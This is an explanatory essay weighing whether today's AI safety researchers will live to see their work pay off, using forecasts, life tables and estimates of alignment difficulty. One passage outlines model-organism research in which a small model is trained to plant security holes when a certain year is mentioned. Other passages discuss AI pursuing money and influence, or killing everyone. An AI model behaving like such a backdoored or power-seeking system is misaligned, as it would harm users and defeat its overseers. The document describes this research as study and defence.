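# Longtermism and the time horizon of AI safety research: will today's researchers live to see the results?

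## The argument and what it assumes

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. It is part of AI safety research, which also covers testing, monitoring and other technical work to prevent serious harm from AI. One argument against taking up this research is that it will need decades and trillions of dollars, so the people who do it will die before it produces results.

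AI safety research is hard because a modern AI model's behaviour emerges from hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, that an automated training process sets, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give a model a particular goal, or say with certainty how it would act in situations unlike its training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race towards superintelligence.

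Some alignment researchers build "model organisms", toy settings in which they can examine misalignment with few resources, as the AI news site Transformer describes in *No, alignment isn't solved*. The name comes from biology, where it refers to species such as the fruit fly that are easy to study. A team might, for example, train a small model to write sound code unless a request mentions a certain year, in which case it inserts a security hole. Because the team planted the flaw, it knows what a proposed detection method should find, and it can check whether further training removes the flaw or merely makes it harder to trigger.

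### Timelines and longtermism

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive, and careful forecasters assign probabilities across many years instead of picking one date. Forecasters' estimates of when superintelligence will arrive differ by decades.

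Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word around 2017. Strong longtermism is the view that the long-term future should be the first priority in the most important decisions. Longtermists care a great deal about existential risks (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), and many of them count misaligned AI among the largest. But people who reject longtermism can still have a reason to work on alignment, because a misaligned superintelligence could kill people alive today.

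### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. Making advanced AI safe will take decades of research.
2. It will cost trillions of dollars.
3. The benefit comes only at the end.
4. The people doing the research will be dead by then.
5. People do not, or should not, work for benefits they will not live to see.

Therefore people now alive will not, or should not, do this research.

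No single author appears to state all five. The argument combines claims from different writers, several of whom would reject its conclusion.

The cost in premise 2 does not help show that anyone will be dead; it only makes the sacrifice larger. Premise 4 needs a more specific period than "decades", which could mean twenty years or eighty. A researcher who is 30 today can reasonably expect to be alive in twenty years.

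Premise 5 makes two claims: that people do not work for benefits they will not see, and that they should not. The first is a claim about motivation and leads to a forecast that the research will lack staff and money, while the second is a moral claim and leads to advice. Evidence for the first does not support the second. If distant benefits do discourage researchers, a funder who wants the research done could take that as a reason to pay them more.

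### Who holds which premise

The idea that alignment needs decades (premise 1) has serious defenders, though their claims are more cautious than the premise. *AI governance to avoid extinction*, an essay calling for an eventual worldwide halt to frontier AI, describes the necessary understanding as "potentially requiring decades of dedicated research". Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades because nobody knows how hard the problem is, not because they predict that the work will take fifty years. They accept that a pause of about five years might cut the risk substantially, but want the option of a longer one in case five years is too short.

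A different doubt about premise 1 comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its answer to *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) is that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough, while three hundred years without them would probably end in a wrong theory. The numbers are only illustrative, but if the reasoning is right, years are a poor measure of the task because researchers lack the chance to fail and try again.

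The nearest source for the trillions in premise 2 is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. He suggests that spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, but this is a judgement about what safety is worth, not an estimate of what the research costs. The Indian newspaper DT Next points out in *How much should we spend to avoid AI apocalypse* that the trillions already going into AI are spent on speeding it up.

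Premise 3, that the benefit comes only at the end, draws its support from a gap between present techniques and the eventual problem. Current alignment methods rely on human supervision, and people will not be able to supervise superhuman models reliably, according to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay on the blog For Our Posterity. On that account a technique that works today may count for little later. (The essay's author was nonetheless optimistic, and thought researchers could do real science on the problem as models improved.)

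Others expect the work to produce results gradually. Transformer reports that fewer people now believe alignment has to succeed on the first attempt, and quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it. He argues that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a great deal of capital, they improve slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. Yudkowsky still fears there will not be enough time to iterate. Their disagreement depends on whether the failures that people survive will resemble the one they would not survive. If they do, early alignment work already gives researchers practice on the real problem.

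The bluntest version of premise 4 is a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. The commenter opposes any development of AGI for at least 50 years and tells everyone over about ten that they will live and die as their ancestors did. People in their thirties, the commenter says, may have grandchildren who see a utopia, but will themselves decline as their parents did.

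The comment is odd evidence for the argument. The commenter wants the decades of delay mainly so that humanity can first achieve peace, global governance, a fairer economy and food without animal suffering, not for research, and thinks an effective ban has practically no chance of happening. Contrary to premise 5, the commenter concludes that a rational person must accept the prospect, terrible as it is. The post under which the comment appears says that AI will settle the world's future within about five years, and reminds the heads of AI companies that they will die or flourish along with everybody else. *My most likely reason to die young is AI x-risk*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, also places the danger within its author's lifetime ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).

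*Saying the quiet part out loud* (2023), also on LessWrong, discusses a view close to premise 5. The author considers wanting AGI to arrive at the last moment that still saves him and the people close to him from death, even if that makes it somewhat less safe. He calls this incompatible with longtermism but compatible with how most people behave, since most people value their own lives and their families' far above those of strangers in the future. This preference is weaker than premise 5, because someone who holds it objects only to waiting too long for safety research, not to the research itself. One commenter answered that most decent people would give their lives to prevent the extinction of their civilisation. Another argued that, with timelines this short, making AI safer improves one's own chance of survival more than making it come sooner.

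Another argument for expecting too few alignment researchers does not mention death. *Who aligns the alignment researchers*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares independent alignment work at $90,000 a year with work on making AI more capable at $250,000. Researchers who choose alignment bear the whole loss of income, while the benefit is spread over eight billion people. This collective action problem would remain even if the benefit arrived next year.

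### The older objection: superintelligence is too far away

Before people worried about whether they would live to see the results of AI safety research, a common objection was that the research was premature. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists this objection as "Too Far". It holds that superintelligence is hundreds if not thousands of years away, so devoting people and computing power to its dangers now is a waste. He replies that safety mechanisms may take even longer to develop than superintelligence, in which case the extra time is welcome, and that there is some chance superintelligence will arrive early.

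The objection resembles the five-premise argument but is about wasted effort rather than mortality. If the machines are centuries away, somebody can do the work later with better tools, and that would be true even if today's researchers lived forever. Yampolskiy's first reply defends early research by assuming that research is slow, which is also premise 1, so a good answer to the older objection gives some support to the five-premise argument.

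Yampolskiy lists a related objection, that safety work is impossible until there is a superintelligent AI to experiment on. He answers by pointing to how much safety researchers had already published. This shows that they could do research without one, but not how much of that research would apply to superintelligence.

### Four things "payoff" can mean

The payoff of research is the benefit somebody did it for, and in AI safety "payoff" can mean any of four things. Suppose a 35-year-old researcher starts work in 2026 on a method for detecting hidden flaws in AI models, using model organisms like the one described above, and events then go as follows.

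| Payoff | What happens | Does she live to have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A technique in use | In 2030 a company adopts her method | Yes, at 39 |
| A catastrophe avoided | In 2036 the method flags a model that would have caused a disaster, and the company withdraws it | Yes, at 45, though she cannot know it |
| The safe arrival of superintelligence | It comes in 2085, after a long halt | Probably not; she would be 94 |
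| A good long-term future | It unfolds over many centuries | No |

If the result she works for is a technique in use, premise 3 is false and the argument fails there. If it is avoiding a catastrophe, premise 4 is false, because she is one of the people who go on living. The dates matter in the way the argument assumes only if the result is the safe arrival of superintelligence, since she would be 54 if it came in 2045 instead of 2085. If the result is a good long-term future, the dates hardly matter, because nobody will live to see most of it without enormous gains in lifespan, even if superintelligence arrives next year. The argument therefore has to use one meaning of "results" throughout. It is mistaken if it uses the decades until superintelligence to dismiss every other benefit of the research as well.

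Superintelligence could also arrive safely without leading to a good long-term future. In a comment on *Saying the quiet part out loud*, Matthew Barnett argued that values drift between generations of AI systems, as they do between generations of people. Aligning the first generation of superhuman AI might then only postpone a future that present people would find alien. He concluded that solving alignment may be closer in value to curing ageing for people now alive than to saving 10^50 future lives. Another commenter objected that he was lumping ordinary cultural change together with extermination. If Barnett is right, a larger share of alignment's benefits could reach people alive today than longtermists usually suppose.

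### Why nobody can see an avoided catastrophe

The researcher in the table is alive when the catastrophe is avoided, but she does not know that it was. Other researchers would face the same problem. To see that a method prevented a disaster, they would have to compare the actual world with one in which the method did not exist, and they cannot observe that other world. Doctors testing a vaccine can compare people who received it with people who did not, but there is no comparison group when a danger threatens everyone at once.

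Humanity's survival would be only weak evidence that safety research worked. Suppose people are evenly split on whether a body of research did any good, and that the chance of extinction was 10 percent if it did none (a figure many experts consider about right, according to Scher and colleagues) and 5 percent if it worked. Survival then had a probability of 0.90 if the research was useless and 0.95 if it worked, so seeing humanity survive raises the probability that it worked from 50 percent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent. Even if the research could have removed the danger altogether, that probability would rise only to 53 percent. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to conclude that the research had failed.

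Researchers can observe smaller things, such as a flaw caught in a test or a near miss in use, and these make it more or less credible that a method would stop something worse. But premise 5 is about benefits that people will not "live to see", and that phrase is ambiguous. If seeing a benefit means having it, a researcher sees the benefit of a prevented disaster every day she is alive. If it means knowing that her work produced the benefit, premise 5 would also be an argument against working as a fire inspector, since inspectors usually can't know which fires they prevented.

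### Two routes to a late payoff

If the payoff is the safe arrival of superintelligence, that payoff can come late because technical obstacles unrelated to safety delay superintelligence, or because governments hold it back until researchers have solved alignment.

The "Too Far" objection assumes that the technology for advanced AI is a long way off. Alignment research does not shorten that wait, so a researcher who finishes early has a solution but nothing to apply it to yet. She would, however, be prepared if the technology arrived earlier than expected.

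MIRI proposes a deliberate delay. Under an agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest AI training runs, monitors medium-sized ones and restricts research that advances towards superintelligence. MIRI wrote in its announcement of the report that the halt "could mean decades", given how immature the field is. The conditions for lifting it might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a settled consensus that the field's methods work. Governments might also want answers on unemployment and the concentration of power first, so solving alignment would not automatically end the halt.

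On this route the researcher's position is different, because alignment is one of the things everyone is waiting for. Faster research can bring superintelligence forward, so a person who badly wants to live to see it has a selfish reason to work on alignment or fund it. During the wait, techniques that make existing AI applications safer would keep their value, because the agreement leaves those applications in use, and every year in which the halt prevents a disaster would benefit the people alive in that year. This does not settle whether those people should accept a long wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only the interests of people now alive and often favours moving sooner, even at considerable risk.

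A halt would be hard to arrange. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and they concede that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist. Without a halt, slow research does not by itself lead to a late payoff. If alignment takes fifty years and someone builds superintelligence in ten, most of the researchers will still be alive, but their work will be unfinished when people need it.

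## Whether researchers now working will be alive

Premise 4 is that today's researchers will be dead before their work pays off. Nobody can say whether that is true of a particular person. But forecasters publish probabilities for when AI will arrive and governments publish death rates, and with those anyone can work out the chance that a researcher of a given age lives to see the benefit:

P = Σ p(t) × S(a, t + L)

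Here p(t) is the probability that AI arrives in year t, L is the lag between its arrival and the benefit, and S(a, t + L) is the chance that someone aged a today will still be alive in year t + L. The Σ means that the product is calculated for every possible year and the results are added up. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2075, and the benefit is immediate. A 30-year-old has a 99 percent chance of being alive in 2030 and a 62 percent chance in 2075, so P is half of 99 plus half of 62, or about 80 percent.

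The sum is needed only for payoffs that can't come before AGI or superintelligence. It includes a lag because the researcher may be working for something that comes after AGI. Superintelligence might follow ten years later, and the medicine and wealth that people hope to get from it might take 25. If governments hold AI back until researchers have solved alignment, t already includes the time that alignment takes.

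### How long people live

The US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* applies the 2023 death rates for every age to 100,000 imaginary boys and 100,000 imaginary girls, starting from birth. Of the boys, 97,162 reach 30 and 89,053 reach 54. A man of 30 therefore has a chance of 89,053/97,162, or 92 percent, of living another 24 years. For a woman it is 95 percent. The table also lists the mortality hazard, the chance that someone alive at the start of a year will die during it. For men this is about 0.2 percent at 30, 1.1 percent at 60 and 5.6 percent at 80.

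These are the results for people aged 30, 45 and 60 in 2026, averaging men and women equally:

| AI arrives | Lag | Year of benefit | Aged 30 | Aged 45 | Aged 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0 | 2030 | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| 2030 | 10 | 2040 | 97% | 93% | 81% |
| 2030 | 25 | 2055 | 90% | 75% | 32% |
| 2050 | 0 | 2050 | 94% | 83% | 52% |
| 2050 | 10 | 2060 | 86% | 63% | 14% |
| 2050 | 25 | 2075 | 62% | 13% | under 1% |
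| 2075 | 0 | 2075 | 62% | 13% | under 1% |
| 2075 | 10 | 2085 | 29% | under 1% | 0% |
| 2075 | 25 | 2100 | under 1% | 0% | 0% |

A 30-year-old becomes more likely dead than alive in about 2079 (2077 for a man, 2081 for a woman). If the benefit is immediate, premise 4 is probably true of them only if AI arrives after 2079. If the benefit comes ten years after AI arrives, that date becomes 2069, and if it comes 25 years after, 2054. A 45-year-old becomes more likely dead than alive in about 2064, and a 60-year-old in about 2050.

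Even a 50-year wait would not make premise 4 true of most young researchers. If a ban on AGI ended after exactly 50 years, in 2076, a person who is 30 today would have a 59 percent chance of being alive, and a child who is ten would have an 88 percent chance. The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who wanted no AGI for at least 50 years told everyone over about ten to expect an ordinary death, but that warning fits a ban of more than 70 years.

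The table covers the whole US population. People with degrees and good incomes live longer than the US average, as do people in many other rich countries, so the true figures for most researchers are probably a little higher.

### How old the researchers are

There is little data on the ages of AI safety researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics, and recorded how long they had been in the field but not how old they were. The mean was 4.4 years, with a third having been in the field for two years or less and only 6.5 percent for ten years or more. Students made up 29 percent of the sample. People who are new to the field are not necessarily young, since someone can take up AI safety at 50 after a career in physics.

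*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gives the ages of a sample of 541 AI researchers, not limited to those working on safety. Of these, 68 percent were 35 or younger, 21 percent were between 36 and 45, and about 3 percent were over 55. If safety researchers have a similar spread of ages, and each is assigned an age near the middle of their band, the life table implies that about 89 percent will be alive in 2050 and about 47 percent in 2075. Premise 4 would therefore be false for the great majority of safety researchers if the benefit came in 2050, but true for slightly more than half if it came in 2075.

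The premise is much more plausible for researchers over 55. A 60-year-old researcher has roughly even odds of reaching 2050 and almost no chance of reaching 2075. The sample includes few people in this age group, but some of them probably run laboratories and supervise students.

### When forecasters expect AI to arrive

The latest of the large forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports what a standing panel thought between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel consists of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI is a system on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful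 non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80 percent among both experts and superforecasters. Panellists also estimated the year in which this would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

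It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. It is the halfway point of the 80 percent, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or roughly 40 percent. In the same way the chance is 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065, and the overall chance reaches 50 percent only in about 2057. (This is arithmetic on medians. If each panellist multiplied their own two answers, the median of the results could be somewhat different.)

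With those numbers the sum for a 30-year-old looks like this, taking AGI to be equally likely in every year within a period and the benefit to be immediate:

| AGI arrives | Probability | Chance she is alive | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2039 | 20% | 99% | 19.8% |
| 2039 to 2050 | 20% | 96% | 19.2% |
| 2050 to 2065 | 20% | 88% | 17.6% |
| 2065 to 2100 | 20% | 38% | 7.6% |
| After 2100, or never | 20% | 0% | 0% |
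| Total | 100% | | 64% |

So on the experts' forecast, a 30-year-old has a 64 percent chance of living to see AGI. Of the remaining 36 points, 20 are the chance that AGI does not arrive this century. The rest are the chance that she dies before it arrives: 12 points if it arrives between 2065 and 2100, and less than 4 if it arrives by 2065. If AGI arrives before 2100, she has an 80 percent chance of living to see it.

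The chance of living to see the benefit falls considerably if it comes years after AGI. For a 30-year-old, it falls from 64 percent with no lag to 56 percent with a ten-year lag and 40 percent with a 25-year lag. For a 45-year-old, it falls from 53 percent to 41 and 21, and for a 60-year-old, from 37 percent to 22 and 5. So on this forecast, premise 4 is probably false of a 30-year-old whose goal is AGI itself, but probably true of her if she is working for something that comes 25 years later.

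The panel's dates may be too late. In the same survey, the panel predicted how AI would do on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take humans. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. This is only one benchmark, and AI has been strongest at software, so the result does not show that the experts are wrong about other occupations.

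Other forecasts are much earlier, but several of them are about different events. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI good enough that a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) made the dates slightly earlier again. An AI that replaces programmers is well short of one that outperforms top professionals in every office job, so these dates contradict the experts' 2050 less sharply than they appear to.

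*Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) reports that in February the forecasting website Metaculus, where thousands of people enter predictions, put the chance of AGI at 25 percent by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033. Metaculus's question list on 26 July 2026 gave October 2032 as the forecast date for the "first general AI system". To count, a system must pass several tests, including assembling a model car and holding a long conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. A researcher now aged 30 has a 99 percent chance of being alive in 2033, and one aged 60 has a 92 percent chance.

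The scorecard estimates that experts' median forecasts for AGI moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. It acknowledges that the definitions vary, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert median of 2050 does not fit the claim. Still, if forecasts can move that much in six years, a researcher's chance of living to see AGI depends far more on which forecast is right than on how much she ages in the meantime.

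Forecasts for superintelligence are scarcer. Sentinel, a team of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, defines it as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Its aggregate forecast ranges from 2028 to 2050, with a median of 2039. A researcher who is 30 today has a 97 percent chance of being alive in 2039, and one who is 60 has an 83 percent chance. But the forecast assumes that there is no catastrophe and that neither governments nor AI companies slow AI down. A long international halt of the kind that MIRI proposes would make those dates useless, and premise 4 is strongest in that case. The 35-year-old in the earlier example, who would have to wait until 2085, has a 12 percent chance of living that long.

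### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that a researcher benefits if she is alive when AI arrives. She would get no benefit if AI killed everyone on arrival, so the simplest correction is to multiply by the chance that this does not happen. With the 10 percent risk of extinction that many experts consider about right, the 30-year-old's chance of benefiting falls from 64 percent to 58 percent. At a 50 percent risk, it falls to 32 percent.

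The risk of dying because of AI has little to do with age. If AGI arrives in 2033, a 30-year-old has only a 1.2 percent chance of dying of ordinary causes before then, so a 10 percent chance of dying because of AI would be about eight times as large. On short timelines, AI is the main threat to a young researcher's chances of living to see the results of her work.

Medical progress, however, will probably lower death rates, which the life table holds at their 2023 level, so today's researchers would live longer than the table implies. *Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers* (Maleh, Yaw and Bosley, 2026), which uses US government projections, gives a man who turns 20 in 2026 and is insured through his work a 17 percent chance of dying before the normal retirement age of 67. The life table implies 23 percent for men in general. The gap is probably due partly to insured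 workers being healthier than other people and partly to the projected fall in death rates. American actuaries calculate life expectancy both on the period basis used here and on a cohort basis, which allows for future changes in death rates (Bye, Morgan and Morris, 2026, *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65*).

Ordinary medical progress would change the results less than one might expect. If doctors halved the death rate at every age starting tomorrow, a 30-year-old's chance of being alive in 2075 would rise from 62 to 78 percent, but the year in which she became more likely dead than alive would move only from 2079 to about 2086. The shift is small because the death rate climbs steeply in old age. A man's annual risk of death is 2.3 percent at 70 and 4.5 percent at 78, so halving it would give a man of 78 about the same risk as a man of 70 has now, a gain of about eight years.

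AI might speed up medicine by much more than that, and Bostrom gives this possibility great weight in his model of how long to wait for superintelligence. It would mostly affect the rows of the table with a long lag. A 45-year-old has an 83 percent chance of being alive in 2050 but only a 13 percent chance of being alive in 2075. If AI arrived in 2050 and quickly led to treatments that stopped people dying of old age, the chance of being alive in 2075 would be close to 83 percent. For anyone who expects this, living to see a later benefit depends mainly on surviving until the treatments become available, and the lag before the benefit hardly matters.

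### Whether forecasters choose dates they will live to see

All of these results depend on p(t), and people have long suspected that AI forecasters are influenced by thoughts of their own deaths. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. The law holds that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive at the latest date when they could still be alive to enjoy it. If AI forecasters do this, their dates reflect their hopes and can't be used to work out who will be alive.

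The original evidence was an informal exercise by Maes. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, she collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the years when the predictors would turn 70. But the story comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, as relayed by Kelly, and the data no longer exist.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the law properly in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They started from a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50 percent chance. For 55 of the predictions, they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy and measure the gap between the predicted arrival of AI and the predictor's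 expected death. If the law were true, the gaps would cluster around zero, but only 12 of the 55, or 22 percent, were within five years of zero.

That is close to the result expected by chance. If the predictions had been spread evenly from 30 years before each predictor's expected death to 30 years after it, 17 percent would have fallen in the same ten-year window.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies when AI might arrive, later used a different method on a newer version of the database. If people predict that AI will arrive just before they die, older predictors should expect it sooner, because they have less time left. The correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait was practically zero (−0.017). The group suggests that the law may still hold for predictions of uploading and of the "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, because either might save the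 predictor from dying, while human-level AI would not obviously do so.

Neither test rules out a weaker kind of wishful thinking. Someone who badly wants to see AGI could be satisfied with any date in the next 40 years, so these predictions would not cluster near the predictors' dates of death. Kelly's small search found only that many people expect AI within their lifetimes, which they would also expect if AI really were coming soon.

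The tests are also old, and nobody seems to have repeated them on the forecasters of the 2020s. The limited evidence on recent forecasters does not fit the law well. According to *A Visualization of Changing AGI Timelines 2023-2026* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Their life expectancies can hardly have changed in the same way, so something else changed their minds.

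Armstrong and Sotala did find signs of a different habit, which is to say that AI is about 20 years away, whatever the year. A prediction like that makes the predictor's work sound relevant, and it cannot embarrass anyone until late in their career. Across their whole database 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36 percent, put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. (They also concluded that experts predict no differently from non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her. The error does not affect the comparison with life expectancy.)

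The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave medians of 2047 and 2050, which were then 21 and 24 years away, both within that range. This may be a coincidence, and Metaculus's date is much closer than 16 years. But if the experts chose 2050 partly out of habit, AGI could just as well come much later. Even if it came in 2075, a researcher who is 30 now would more likely than not be alive, while one who is 45 would have about a one in eight chance of living to see it.

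## How much time and money alignment may need

Researchers disagree about how hard alignment is at least as much as forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive. People in the field often compare their views using a graph drawn by Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. Its scale runs from trivial through steam engine, Apollo and P vs. NP to impossible. Apollo is the American programme that landed people on the Moon. P vs. NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answer they can quickly check.

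"As hard as the steam engine" could mean that AI will fail in the ways boilers failed, or that making AI safe will take as much work as the steam engine did. Only the second meaning leads to an estimate in years.

### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

The LessWrong post *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* attempts that comparison. Its figures are rough, because the author asked AI models to estimate how many person-years (years of full-time work by one person) went into each of Olah's examples.

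Making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years between 1700 and 1900, and boiler inspectors did most of that work. Rocketry took 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years between 1903 and the end of the Apollo programme in 1972, and NASA and its contractors did nearly all of that in the last 14 years. Mathematicians have put only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P versus NP in the 55 years since Stephen Cook framed it. The post's guess is that a solution will take 6,000 to 60,000 in total. At the average pace so far, that would take 110 to 550 years from when Cook framed the problem.

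P versus NP may therefore need no more work than the steam engine did. Progress is slow because few people can work on the problem and they lack the idea needed to solve it, which a government cannot buy the way the United States bought a Moon landing.

The post estimates that alignment and other AI safety work since 2001 adds up to 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a middle value of about 10,000, and guesses that the job is 10 to 20 percent done. It concludes that AI safety is probably harder than the steam engine and easier than Apollo. Rocketry received a similar amount of work between 1945 and 1954. According to the post, most informed observers in 1954 would have said that a Moon landing was decades or generations away, but it came 15 years later.

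With these figures anyone can work out how many years remain. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate g, the total work done so far grows at about the same rate, and the time needed to get from today's total W₀ to a final total W is

T = ln(W / W₀) / ln(1 + g)

Technical AI safety staff grew by about 21 percent a year between 2010 and 2025. The table starts from 10,000 person-years and compares continued growth at that rate with hiring that only replaces people who leave.

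| Work that alignment needs | Total person-years | Years left if staff grow 21% a year | Years left if staff stay constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As much as steam-engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 10 |
| If it is now 10 to 20 percent done | 50,000 to 100,000 | 8 to 12 | 21 to 47 |
| As much as Apollo and earlier rocketry | about 3.5 million | 31 | about 1,800 |

If the field grows steadily, even a task the size of Apollo would end in about 2057. A researcher who is 30 today has roughly an 88 percent chance of living until then. But the field would by then employ some 670,000 people. Without growth, nobody now alive would see the task finished. Whether alignment takes "decades" therefore depends partly on how many people governments, companies and donors pay to work on it.

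The table cannot show where alignment belongs on Olah's scale. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the evidence does not yet rule out Apollo. He is somewhat sceptical that the problem is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close. He considers current models fairly well aligned. But people can still check what these models do, and most of their misbehaviour is visible, so researchers can find a fault and train it away. If every future fault were like that, he would put alignment at steam-engine level or below.

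He expects harder faults to come from training AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, where acquiring money and influence helps. At the start of 2024 he gave this kind of training a 20–25 percent chance of causing a catastrophic problem. He still considers it the most worrying possibility, and developers had hardly begun such training when he wrote. Some of the evidence has been reassuring, and he has cut his estimate of the chance that the initial training on huge amounts of text is enough to produce a misaligned model from 5–10 percent to 1–5 percent.

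Even if alignment is only as hard as developing the steam engine, a mistake could still be fatal. Thomas Savery patented the first commercial steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot left out brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and allegedly drove the vehicle into a wall. Later engineers could learn from his mistake, but nobody could learn from a comparable one in a superintelligent AI if it killed everyone. The person-years engineers needed to make boilers safe would then be a poor guide to how much work alignment needs, because those engineers learned from many explosions.

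*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* says that people who think alignment is about as hard as P versus NP usually believe that most current work will be useless for superintelligence and that the missing piece is some abstract advance few people are looking for. The post expresses doubt about this view, because safety in aviation or nuclear power came mostly from adding precautions until the result was safe enough, and seldom from a single discovery. It allows that a whole science could be missing, as thermodynamics was when steam engines were first built. If so, we can't infer much about how much work is left from the person-years spent so far.

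### Problems that might take a century

Some people who have thought about alignment for a long time think the safest approaches depend on solving several hard philosophical problems, which could take a century or more even if people start today. One such problem might be what an AI should do when the person it serves would want something else after more thought. If the work does take a century, nobody now doing it would live to see the answers. The people who hold this view take that timescale as a reason to begin at once, because starting when AGI is visibly ten years away would be far too late.

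A sceptic would answer that philosophy will help little, and that researchers will do more useful work once they can see what advanced AI systems look like. But researchers can do both kinds of work, and following the sceptic's advice would be harmful if it is wrong.

Some reply that a solution can feel decades away shortly before somebody finds it. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later he and his brother flew. Yudkowsky has used the story to argue that AGI could arrive with little warning. Others have pointed out that the argument applies equally to alignment, since researchers who do not yet know how to solve a problem feel much the same whether the answer is one year away or thirty.

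The Wright story is good evidence that researchers are unreliable judges of how far off a result is, but it does not show that the result is close. For most of a century, physicists have estimated that commercial fusion power is decades away. So the reply weakens confidence that alignment will take a hundred years about as much as confidence that it will take ten.

### Why more staff may not make it faster

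The table above counts every person-year as equally useful, no matter who works it or when. This is wrong if alignment needs a lot of serial time, meaning the calendar time research takes because each step depends on the one before.

Suppose a project has ten steps, and each step takes one team two years. If every step needs the result of the previous one, the project takes 20 years even with ten teams, because only one team can work at a time. If the steps are independent, one team still needs 20 years, but ten teams can take a step each and finish in two. The work comes to 20 team-years in both cases. Most real projects mix dependent and independent steps. If five steps form a chain and the other five are independent, ten teams need ten years, because the chain takes that long.

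Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in *A note about differential technological development* that alignment is shortest on serial time, meaning time for work that must be done in sequence. In his simplified example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, for instance with 180 researchers over five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join in, so the whole project takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, anyone who brings it forward by two years makes it impossible to finish alignment in time, even if they also complete all 900 person-years of parallel work.

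Soares was arguing against researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying that their work also helps alignment. He thinks that studying how existing models behave is fairly easy to divide among many people, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is not. For example, he doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without years of solitary rethinking. He also thinks that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and that replacing them takes a new generation, trained in the old framework but young enough to see past it. If alignment needs three such replacements, five years will not be enough, and even 25 seems fast to him.

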